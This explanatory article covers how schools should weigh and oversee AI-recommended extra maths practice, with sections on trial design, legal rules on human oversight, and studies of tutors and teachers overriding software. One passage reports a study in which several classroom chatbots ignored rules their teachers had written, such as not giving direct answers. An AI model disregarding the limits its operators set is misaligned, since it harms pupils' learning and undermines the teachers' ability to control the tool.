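One pupil's score has a standard error of about 3.2 or 3.3 points, according to NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026). The difference between the before and after scores has a standard error of about 4.6 points (3.25 × √2), nearly three times the gain. The pupil would have to improve by about 9 points, almost a school year's growth, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

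The 1.6 points are also the gain from the full plan. The trial includes an eighth of the practice, which would add 0.2 points if the gain is proportional. An average pupil gains about one point in three weeks of ordinary lessons. Even a perfect test wouldn't show what she would have scored without the practice. Researchers deal with both problems by comparing large groups, and Bettinger and colleagues needed thousands of pupils to detect effects of about 0.09 SD.

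More frequent testing helps less than one might expect. In Thornblad and Christ's *Curriculum-based measurement of reading* (2014), 40 second-graders took a short reading check every day for six weeks, but the estimates of their progress were still only of marginal quality. Van Norman, Christ and Newell (2017) suggest that judging one pupil's reading progress may take three months or more of data if the pupil's rate of improvement is close to the target, but less if it is far from it.

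The trial should therefore look for a large change in one specific skill. Her teacher can give her ten paper problems on fractions with different denominators before the trial starts and ten similar ones at the end. Suppose she gets four right at the start. By luck, a pupil who can really do 40% of such problems will get six or more right about one time in six, but eight or more only about one time in 80. The teacher could also add a few problems on decimals, which she isn't practising. If she improves as much on those, ordinary lessons may be the cause.

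The adults should agree on a stopping rule before the trial begins. For the girl, it might be:

- Stop at once if the practice upsets her on two days in the same week.
- Stop after three weeks if she gets fewer than six problems right, and look for an earlier idea that she missed.
- If she gets six or seven right, continue for two more weeks, but only once.
- If she gets eight or more right and is still willing, discuss whether she needs the rest of the plan.

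Without a rule, either result could become a reason to continue, since a poor score suggests that she needs more practice and a good score suggests that the practice is working. Farber warns that decision makers tend to find support for the view they already favour and ignore evidence against it. An enthusiastic teacher and a sceptical father could easily interpret a score of seven out of ten in opposite ways.

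### Step 5: Record the reasons and a review date

The girl's record needs only a few lines. It might note that the trial takes 20 minutes a day from recess and none from music, that she began with four problems right out of ten, and that the adults rejected the full plan because they doubted the predicted gain. It should also include the stopping rule and what each adult expects. If her teacher predicts eight right answers and her father five, they can later check whose prediction was closer, instead of both misremembering that they had expected the result.

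The review meeting should be on the last Friday of the trial, and the girl should attend. If nobody arranges the meeting, the practice should end that day. Otherwise a three-week trial could easily last until the summer because everyone is busy.

### Two pupils for whom the answer changes

A boy in the same class needs 220 points in the summer test to enter the course that leads to algebra. His teacher expects him to score 218, with an SD of 4 points, which gives him a 31% chance of getting in. A gain of 1.6 points would raise that chance to about 46%. If his parents think getting in is worth as much as a full SD of learning, those 15 percentage points add 0.15 to the gain of 0.10. With the same loss of 0.06, the break-even weight rises from 1.67 to about 4.2.

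The plan looks reasonable for him even on the more pessimistic forecast. A true gain of 0.04 SD would raise his chance to about 37%, and the total benefit would be 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, the same as the girl's on the optimistic forecast. A three-week trial at half the dose would use a quarter of the time he has left, so he would do better to start the full plan and review it after three weeks. For a pupil expected to score 235, the extra points would make almost no difference to getting a place.

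Another pupil asks for the extra work because she enjoys maths and finds recess dull. The adults judge her loss to be 0.02, so the break-even weight is 5 if the gain is 0.10 and 2 if it is 0.04. Most people would let her do it. Her teacher should still ask why she wants to miss recess, because a bullied child might make the same request. He should also make sure she can change her mind.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

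Nobody can measure 0.06 of a child's wider development. The break-even weights for the girl run from 0 to 6.67, so anyone who wants a particular answer can find inputs that give it. Farber doubts that people who can't reliably estimate a quantity will do much better at setting bounds on it, and thinks the method's simplicity may make them overconfident. A parent might also object that music and fractions are different kinds of good, with no common scale for comparing them. Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind, but argues that people can't make a decision without giving them some value.

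The objection would be decisive if the school let the calculation make the decision, but the school should use it to see which disagreement matters. Suppose the girl's father and teacher both give the loss the same weight as learning, but her teacher expects a gain of 0.10 and her father expects 0.04. They want the same thing for her and disagree only about the size of the gain, so better information from the vendor could settle the argument.

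Now suppose that they both expect a gain of 0.10, but her father gives the loss a weight of 4 and her teacher a weight of one half. With a loss of 0.06, her father would refuse even if the gain were 0.20, the top of the plausible range, while her teacher would accept any gain above 0.03. They would do better to talk about why recess matters so much to one of them, or to look for a plan that takes less of it, than to ask for more evidence about the software.

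They can have that conversation without a formula, and Farber thinks less formal methods may sometimes work better. The teacher could ask her father whether he would still refuse if the practice worked twice as well, and whether he would agree if it took half the time.

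## Choosing who decides, and what the law requires

The girl's teacher and father can meet to discuss one plan, but a school with hundreds of pupils can't hold a meeting about every recommendation. It has to choose in advance which decisions to leave to the software, which need a teacher and which need the parents too. The law settles part of this, though for everyday practice the choice is mostly the school's. American special-education law gives some decisions to a team that includes the parents, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of software that grades pupils or places them in courses.

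### Five arrangements

The staff times in the table are rough guesses for a class of 25.

| Arrangement | School example | Staff time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software acts within limits a teacher set | A maths program chooses the problems, for at most 20 minutes a day | An hour a term to set and test the limits | The limits don't do what the teacher intended, or nobody updates them |
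| The software acts and a teacher can step in | The program moves a pupil to a new topic and alerts the teacher if the pupil stalls | A few minutes in every lesson | The teacher is busy and notices too late |
| The software drafts and a teacher approves | The program proposes each pupil's plan for the week | 50 minutes a week, at two minutes a plan | The teacher approves plans without reading them |
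| The software only informs a decision that people take | Staff look at a dropout score while discussing who should get a mentor | Half an hour for each pupil they discuss | The score dominates the discussion, or nobody looks at it |
| A team that includes the parents decides | The team chooses a special-education placement | Seven hours a pupil: five adults for an hour, plus two hours of preparation | Staff settle the matter before the parents arrive |

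Molenaar's levels of automation describe a whole product, but these arrangements apply to one decision at a time, so a single program can work under several of them. The girl's teacher could let the program choose any problem for up to 20 minutes a day and require his approval for more time. He would spend no time on individual problems but would still decide how much of her day the program takes.

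A teacher makes the final decision whether the software drafts a plan or supplies only a score. But a draft takes effect as soon as the teacher clicks "approve", and changing it means extra work. When the software supplies only a score, staff have to come up with a plan themselves, which takes longer but is more likely to bring in options the software doesn't offer.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

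A model from the European Commission's research service sorts decisions by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published it in a 2020 report on technology and the teaching profession, and AI4T's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), part of a course on AI for teachers, adapts it. The model has three positions:

- **Teacher in the loop.** Software that marks a high-stakes exam or diagnoses a learning disability could do severe harm. It should only recommend, and give an educator enough information to review the recommendation before anything happens.
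- **Teacher over the loop.** When an adaptive platform suggests a learning activity, it is enough for an educator to keep an overview.
- **Teacher out of the loop.** An educational app that a child uses outside school, with a low chance of slight harm, needs no oversight from a teacher.

None of these examples covers harm that is unlikely but severe, such as when a reliable placement tool misplaces one pupil in 200. A school could reasonably decide that the severity of the harm outweighs its low probability and keep a person involved in placement decisions, since the tool's average accuracy doesn't help a pupil it misplaces.

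Some arithmetic shows why likelihood and severity matter, and also why review can fail to pay. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one. Let H be the harm from a wrong decision, B the loss from rejecting a right one, and R the cost of the review. Review is worth having if

p × c × H − (1 − p) × f × B > R

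Suppose one exercise in ten is badly chosen and wastes two minutes of a pupil's time, and a teacher who checked every exercise would catch half the bad ones. Each check would then save the pupil six seconds on average. If a check took ten seconds, it would take more of the teacher's time than it saved of the pupil's, even if the teacher never rejected a good exercise. With 25 pupils each doing 20 exercises a day, the checks would take the teacher 83 minutes a day.

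Now suppose that a program recommends a maths course and is wrong one time in ten, and that each wrong placement means 60 hours of lessons at the wrong level. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves an average of three hours per pupil, for half an hour's work. But the reviewer will also reject some good recommendations, and suppose each of those mistakes also leads to 60 hours at the wrong level. If the reviewer rejects 2% of good recommendations, the net saving is still 1.9 hours per pupil. At 5%, it shrinks to 18 minutes, which is less than the review takes. This comparison crudely treats an hour of a pupil's time as equal to an hour of a teacher's, but it shows that serious consequences don't justify a review unless the reviewer is also good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

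The model also has to account for how easily a decision can be reversed and how quickly it must be made. A wrong decision does less harm if it can be undone within days, provided someone is checking for mistakes. Small decisions can also add up, so the school should judge the severity of the whole series. A program that misjudges a pupil in the same way every day for a year is making a large mistake, even if each unnecessary exercise is trivial. As Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) point out in *AI and Human Oversight*, review also takes time. Some decisions, such as when to give a hint, can't wait for it, so the teacher has to set the limits beforehand. If a pupil types something that suggests they are in danger, the software should alert an adult at once rather than hold the message for a scheduled review.

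| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | How easily staff can undo it | Time to decide | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next exercise | Frequent but slight | Within minutes | Seconds | The software acts within limits a teacher set |
| 40 minutes of extra practice a day | Moderate | Within days, though the lost recess doesn't come back | Days | The software drafts, and the teacher approves after asking the pupil and a parent |
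| A lower maths group | Serious | With difficulty after a term | Weeks | The score informs a decision by staff, who consult the parents |
| A special-education placement | Severe, whether the pupil gets the wrong help or none | Slowly, often over years | Weeks or months | A team that includes the parents decides |

The daily practice is the hardest decision to assign. If a school considered only severity, it might let the program start the practice and rely on the teacher to step in. But the girl's teacher would then have to notice that she was missing recess and music, which no dashboard shows. He can read the proposal in two minutes and has days to do so before the practice starts. A move to a lower maths group or a special-education placement is even less urgent, so a vendor's promise of instant decisions is worth little.

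### Whether a teacher's settings do what the teacher meant

Letting software act within limits is the cheapest of the five arrangements, but it works only if the software stays within them. In an older maths program, a teacher can set a 20-minute cap in a settings menu. Limits for a chatbot are instructions the teacher writes in ordinary language, and the underlying AI model may not follow them.

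In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how 27 American middle-school teachers set up classroom chatbots at workshops in the summer of 2026. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to build and test a chatbot. They described its purpose and rules in their own words, could give it a character and a tone, and chose one of six AI models to run it. Fourteen of the teachers wrote boundaries into the rules, such as not giving direct answers or not answering off-topic questions.

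The researchers then compared the chatbots' replies with what the teachers had written. An AI model scored each reply from 1 to 4 on four criteria, and a chatbot passed a criterion if it scored 3 or 4 overall.

| What the replies had to match | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question the teacher had typed | 24 | 88.9% |
| The character and tone | 22 | 81.5% |
| The rules | 19 | 70.4% |
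| The purpose | 16 | 59.3% |

Most of the chatbots answered the question in the right voice, but eight failed to follow the rules. Someone who tried one for two minutes could easily miss this, because a broken rule is harder to notice than a friendly, relevant reply. One teacher found that one model followed an instruction not to give the answer, while another ignored it. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, practising with an ordinary chat interface lowered exam scores, but practising with a tutor that held back the answers did not. A chatbot that ignores this rule could therefore reduce how much pupils learn.

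The figure for purpose probably understates how well the chatbots did. To get full marks, a single reply had to serve everything in the stated purpose, which one reply can't do when the purpose is, for example, to help pupils plan a whole science project. With only 27 chatbots, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The scoring seems fairly sound, since the AI's scores exactly matched the researchers' in 83% of the ratings the researchers checked, although they had refined the scoring instructions on those same conversations.

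The teachers typed the test questions themselves. Pupils who want the answer will push much harder than a teacher at a workshop, so the chatbots might break more rules in class. But the teachers had only an hour, and some found the settings confusing and asked for examples and templates, so they might write better rules with practice. A teacher can test a chatbot by pretending to be a lazy pupil for ten minutes and asking for the answer in several ways. They should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

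The teachers also discussed how they would monitor pupils' use of the chatbots. They would rather get an alert when a pupil needed attention than read every conversation, and one warned that parents might not want a teacher watching everything their child does.

### Which school uses the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates AI by what people use it for. A few uses are illegal, and a longer list of "high-risk" uses is legal under strict conditions. Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a presentation by a legal officer at the European Commission's AI Office, sets out the four high-risk uses in education:

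- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

According to the Act's explanatory text, part of which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, the Act lists such systems because they may determine the course of a person's education and career and may perpetuate discrimination.

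The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count an evaluation as high-risk only if it contributes to a final judgement, such as an end-of-year grade, that affects the pupil's path through education. Feedback during learning doesn't count. This is narrower than a plain reading of the list of high-risk uses, which would include an adaptive maths program because it evaluates what a pupil has learned and uses the result to steer what comes next.

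| Use | Status in the draft guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program that adjusts the difficulty of practice | Not high-risk | It supports learning and decides nothing final |
| A learning assistant whose unit reports feed into final grades | High-risk | It affects the final grade |
| A tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk | It assesses the level of education a pupil will get |
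| A classifier that recommends special-education placements | High-risk | The same |
| A calculator that averages the marks for a final grade | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| A course recommender that pupils use for themselves | Not high-risk | The school doesn't use it to decide |

The narrow view makes sense in practice, because few schools could formally oversee every spelling game. But the guidelines are a draft, and a court could read the words about steering a pupil's learning more broadly.

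The girl's program is therefore probably not high-risk while it only chooses her practice. That would change if its score counted towards her final grade or decided her maths course. Classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends, but Article 25 of the Act covers customers who change that purpose. A school that uses a practice program's scores to place pupils in courses could become the "provider" of a high-risk system, with the legal duties of a manufacturer, though few head teachers are likely to know this.

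The European Commission's guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, and that a vendor can't escape the category by requiring a teacher to sign off. Splitting a placement tool into harmless-looking parts doesn't work either, because the parts are assessed together under the guidelines. A system can be exempt if it only does narrow procedural or preparatory work, improves something a person has already done, or looks for patterns in past decisions. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, and the Commission expects educational systems to do this often.

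The European Commission's *AI Act* page states that, since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to recognise emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces or voices, so using AI to detect boredom from a pupil's webcam image is illegal. The ban does not cover a weekly question about how confident the pupil feels, and it seems not to cover software that infers frustration from a run of wrong answers. It limits how developers can measure wider development, since analysing the girl's face would be one obvious way to detect that she has come to dread fractions.

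### What human oversight has to include

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page gives the full text. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
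- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that sorts pupils into three maths sets needs less human oversight than one that decides university admissions. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for some systems that identify people from biometric data, so one overseer is enough under the AI Act for a special-education placement.

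Much of Article 14 concerns the design of the product, but schools also have duties. Limante lists human oversight, staff training, representative data and record-keeping through logs. Some schools may have to inform the people affected, and public bodies have to register their use of a high-risk system and may have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* on Eduverse, an education-law database, pupils and parents can complain to a national authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on a high-risk system. Companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches.

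None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other uses on the same list, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline confirms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

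The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to schools. They used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This fits poorly with Article 14, which depends on a teacher knowing what the system can't do. A school that buys a placement tool in 2026 has no high-risk duties under the Act for another year, but it can still ask the vendor how a teacher overrides the output, and refuse to buy if the vendor has no good answer.

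### Decisions by software alone

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a school relied on a contract or consent, the pupil could still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. According to the regulation's preamble, such decisions should not concern children. Courts use the preamble as guidance but are not bound by it.

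Refusing a pupil a place at a school would almost certainly count as significant, but choosing the next exercise would not. A lawyer could argue either way about assigning forty minutes of practice a day.

Article 22 also leaves a large gap, because it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The right doesn't apply if a teacher approves the program's plan, provided the approval is more than a formality. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a placement tool remains high-risk however carefully the teacher reviews its output.

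### Special education in the United States

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the main American law on special education, long predates the current debate about AI, but it specifies who decides more clearly than the AI Act does. A team writes each child's education plan. The team includes the parents, a special-education teacher, usually a teacher from the child's ordinary class, someone from the school district, someone who can explain what the test results mean for teaching, and, where appropriate, the child. A group that includes the parents and people who know the child decides the placement.

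The law forbids schools to use any single measure or assessment as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what programme is appropriate. Evaluators have to use a variety of tools, including information from the parents, and each tool has to be valid for its purpose. A risk score can therefore be one piece of evidence but not the sole basis for the decision, even if it is more accurate than the people deciding. A score that a vendor designed for choosing maths exercises would hardly qualify as evidence of a disability.

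When a district proposes to change a child's placement, it must give the parents written notice that describes the records and assessments it relied on. If these included an AI tool's score, the notice should mention it. Parents must consent before the first evaluation and before special education begins. After that, federal law gives them no veto, but they can challenge the district's decision at a hearing.

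IDEA doesn't stop a teacher from drafting the plan with a chatbot before the meeting, so its protection could weaken without anyone breaking a rule. A polished 12-page draft can make the parents feel that the decision has already been made. The team would do better to hear from the parents before anyone shows a draft.

### Rules from the UK and the American states

In January 2026 the UK's Department for Education extended its safety standards for generative AI in schools to cover children's development, with sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Software for pupils should, for example, offer hints before full answers and avoid encouraging children to treat it as a person. The standards are meant for suppliers and for schools choosing products, and are not an Act of Parliament. They apply to chatbots and similar tools, but not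 to an older maths program without generative AI, even if a child spends far more of the day using it. They also concern how software interacts with pupils, so they would not settle whether the girl's school should take the 40 minutes out of recess.

California has gone further than most places in defining human review. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on significant decisions, which include admission to educational programmes, the award of credentials, suspension and expulsion. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to larger businesses, which might include a commercial chain of private schools, but not to state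 schools.

The federal government may challenge state rules like these. A presidential order of December 2025 aims to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The Heritage Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026), a paper from a conservative think tank that broadly supports the administration's aims, notes that the order contains no exception for education and argues that overriding the states in that area would be unlawful.

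The same paper argues that parents should have more say over whether a child uses such software at all. Federal law requires websites to obtain a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, but guidance from the Federal Trade Commission lets schools consent on the parents' behalf if the data serve only an educational purpose. The Heritage Foundation objects that the law itself doesn't give schools this power. If the foundation is right, the girl's father should have been asked for consent before the program recorded any of her answers. Being asked would help a parent who objects to the whole program more than it would help one who objects only to 40 minutes of it.

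### How much review makes a decision human

Suppose a deputy head approves 60 recommended course placements in half an hour and changes none. Officially, the deputy head made every decision, but it is hard to say what they contributed. No law discussed here sets a minimum review time or a share of recommendations that a reviewer must reject.

European data-protection authorities have said that review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to a school placement score that staff almost always follow. The UK has since rewritten its version of Article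 22 around "meaningful human involvement", which shifts the argument to what counts as meaningful.

A low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving outputs without checking them, because a careful reviewer should accept nearly everything from a tool that is right 98% of the time. Asking what the reviewer knew that the software didn't would tell us more. The deputy head would meet California's requirement for authority, but probably not its requirement to review other relevant information, since 30 seconds is too short to read a pupil's work.

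Whether the person or the AI acts first can also matter. In one of the European Commission's examples of exempt use, a supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and then uses AI to check. The Commission treats the AI as improving on something a person has already done. If the software raised the suspicion first and left the supervisor to confirm it, it would be high-risk. The exemption seems doubtful, because the tool analyses the student's keystrokes and might well count as profiling. Even so, in placement decisions too, a teacher who writes down a view before seeing the score has clearly contributed something, and the school can show it.

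Laws on AI and laws on education may also conflict over who the human should be. Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, examines this problem in European universities, where rules on grading and admissions apply alongside the AI Act's oversight requirement and can have conflicting aims. Schools could face the same difficulty if, for example, national law has a class council decide whether a pupil repeats a year, but the vendor's instructions are written for a single trained overseer.

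### Who is liable

If the girl's teacher follows the program's advice and she loses a term of music without benefit, or the teacher rejects it and she fails the summer test, it isn't clear that anyone owes her anything. The AI Act imposes duties and fines but doesn't settle who compensates a pupil. The European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI and withdrew it in 2025. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, provide compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property and lost data, but they don't list losses such as a year in the wrong maths course.

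American courts have mostly refused to award damages for poor teaching alone, partly because they can't tell what a pupil would have learned otherwise. But in special education, a hearing officer can order a district to provide the help a child should have had. The district owes that help whether the mistake came from a teacher or from software the teacher relied on.

Schools or their districts are usually liable for what their teachers do at work, so a teacher is unlikely to pay personally but may still be blamed. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning from medicine that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that began inside an opaque system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They also cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argues that people often can't provide the oversight that policies require, and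 that these policies then make faulty software seem legitimate. Green would require institutions to show that a system and its oversight work before anyone uses it.

For the deputy head with 60 placements, that seems fairer than holding one person responsible for errors they had 30 seconds to find. It would suit the girl's teacher less well, because he knows her and has time to think. But even he has an incentive to follow the program's advice. If things go badly, he can point to the recommendation if he accepted it, but there will be a record that he was warned if he didn't. A school that wants teachers to override the program when they think it is wrong needs to tell them beforehand that it will support a reasoned decision, whether or not they follow the program's advice.

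## What happens when teachers review and override the system

Few studies have measured whether pupils benefit when teachers override the system, and their results differ partly because they looked at different kinds of override. Tutors in a British trial mostly changed the pace and wording of an AI's messages, and their pupils did well. American algebra teachers took some pupils off a topic before those pupils had mastered it, and they scored lower than their classmates.

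### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on the British trial, in which a person approved what the software drafted. The software was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Their classes already spent an hour a week on Eedi, an online maths platform.

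Eedi asks multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a particular misconception. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then asked the same question again. Ninety-one pupils, chosen at random, got a short hint written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 got a one-to-one chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

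In the supervised chats, LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception. It was told to ask short guiding questions and never give the answer. The chats had a human in the loop in the strict sense, because a tutor read every draft before anything reached a pupil. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved, edited or replaced each draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

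LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 74.4% unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they altered only a character or two, usually to delete an emoji. The researchers sorted the 926 changed drafts by the main reason for the change.

| Reason for the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | The pupil has the right answer and the draft asks why it is right. The tutor gives the reason instead |
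| Clarity | 33.6% | The draft asks what subtracting 0 from 20 means here. The tutor asks how many students are in the class |
| Tone | 19.5% | The tutor changes "Okay" to "Great" |

Tutors edited the pacing mostly to avoid frustrating pupils. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had reached the answer and wanted to go. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this, and one said pupils often "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Some changes in tone relied on the tutors' memory of pupils. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

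The tutors found no harmful messages and five factual errors, such as a wrong highest common factor for 6 and 9. That is about one error for every 720 messages they read. The true number may be higher, because the check for errors covered only the drafts that tutors had changed and would have missed mistakes in messages they approved as written.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right at the second try | At least one later question in the unit right | First question of the next unit right |
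|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a hint at helping pupils correct the mistake. The last column is a better measure of learning, because pupils answered that question on a new topic without help. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors alone, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The LearnLM team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Its ten-point lead over hints is more certain, with an interval of 4.6 to 15.4. Pupils who had needed no help on the previous unit got 69.0% of these questions right, so pupils who had chatted with LearnLM were close to catching up with them.

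A pupil could chat with a human tutor one week and with LearnLM the next. Comparing both kinds of help on the same pupils made a small trial more informative, but the trial can't show what a year of either would do. The researchers measured learning with a single multiple-choice question on the same day. Three of the interviewed tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own chats, the trial understates LearnLM's advantage. The companies that ran the trial also made the model and the platform.

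### What the supervision added

No pupils in the trial chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial doesn't show how the tutors' edits affected learning. The edits may have been essential, since a pupil who gives up in irritation learns nothing more from the chat. They may also have made no difference, or even done some harm, because a tutor who supplies the reason for an answer keeps the conversation moving but leaves the pupil with less to work out.

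The trial doesn't show that AI can teach reliably "on its own", because a qualified teacher read every message and changed a quarter of them. *Research Notes*, from Stanford SCALE, an initiative that reviews education research, nevertheless takes the results to suggest that it can.

A larger trial that began in spring 2026 has the same gap. Its public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), describes four groups of pupils. One gets written and recorded material, another gets a human tutor, and the other two each get a different version of an AI tutor. Tutors supervise both versions. Eedi's *Launched* reports that the trial covers 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks. It calls the first trial's findings "signposts, not conclusions" and gives summer 2026 as the date for the new results.

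The new trial compares two versions of the AI tutor. One is given only the current question and the likely misconception, while the other is also given the pupil's past performance and earlier misconceptions. If the better-informed version teaches better, part of what tutors contribute when they override the system is information that a school could give to the software. Each pupil stays in one group throughout and takes an independent maths test at the end.

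Another approach leaves the tutor in charge and has the AI make suggestions. Stanford SCALE describes a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers a tutor three replies to choose from, edit or regenerate. Among 1,000 primary-school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was as much as nine points for pupils of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors, which suggests that advice helps the least skilled people most. This trial didn't test the AI working alone either.

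Studies of AI teaching students directly have reached different results. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors on video calls and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026) describes emerging research in which the human tutor's level of involvement appears to be a key factor.

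These studies involved different students and different AI tutors, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the value of supervision. Measuring that would take a trial in which the same AI teaches some pupils with a supervisor and others without. Research is growing quickly, but mostly on other questions. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies able to show cause and effect in November, up from 20 in March, with faster growth in studies of AI that pupils use than of AI that educators use.

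### Algebra teachers who moved pupils on

Tutors in the LearnLM trial changed individual messages. Teachers who used Cognitive Tutor, the older American maths program, could move a pupil to a different section before the pupil reached the mastery threshold.

*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) analysed the program's records for 4,460 pupils in 18 high schools. The schools had taken part in a large randomised trial of the program's algebra course, run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of pupils in the second year.

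Teachers rarely overrode the program. They moved pupils out of 0.8% of sections in the first year and 2.1% in the second. In these schools the program moved pupils on without mastery far more often, in 13% and 15% of sections, because the pupils had run out of problems. In Texas, however, teachers ended about 14% of sections in the second year.

Pupils whom a teacher had moved at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower (margin of error 0.06) on the final algebra test than classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. A drop of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

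However, teachers chose whom to move, and they may have chosen pupils who were already likely to score low. A pupil who had missed three weeks of lessons, for example, would probably have been behind on the program and done badly on the test anyway. Israni and colleagues calculated that if they had missed a factor that predicted both the moves and the final scores as strongly as the pretest did, the margin would widen to 0.14, and the loss could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.29 SD. A weaker hidden factor would widen the margin only to 0.07. Pupils probably learned less algebra because they were moved on, but the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

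The estimated effect of being moved on also varied widely between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, being moved on was associated with a higher score in about one classroom in five. Some teachers may have been much better than others at judging when a pupil should move on, although the classes differed in other ways too.

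The records also give some idea of why teachers stepped in. In the three states that accounted for most of the moves, about 40% of moves came after at least three-quarters of the class had finished the section, so the teacher was probably helping a slower pupil catch up. In Texas in the second year, teachers often moved many pupils out of a section on the same day. Moves became more common overall after December, and teachers in Kentucky made most of theirs in May.

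Israni and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in these moves was associated with each level of the school system.

| Source of the variation | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| School | 30% | 43% |
| State | 20% | 21% |
| Topic | 16% | 14% |
| Classroom | 7% | 6% |
| Individual pupil | 3% | 1% |

If teachers had mainly been responding to lasting differences between children, the pupil's share should have been much larger. The table suggests that they were mostly following the practices of their school or state. They may also have responded to short-term changes in individual pupils, such as a bad week. Those responses would fall into the unexplained part, which makes up the remaining 24% and 15%, but even that is smaller than the share associated with schools.

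The final test covered only algebra, and nobody measured what else pupils might have gained when teachers moved them. A teacher might have spared a pupil two weeks of failing at the same kind of problem, or let a slower pupil work on the same topic as friends. The pupil might have kept some confidence, or missed less of another subject. Some of these benefits could justify a loss of 0.15 SD in algebra, but the loss might not be justified if the teacher only wanted the whole class to be at the same point in the course by May.

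### Why the program did better when schools followed it less

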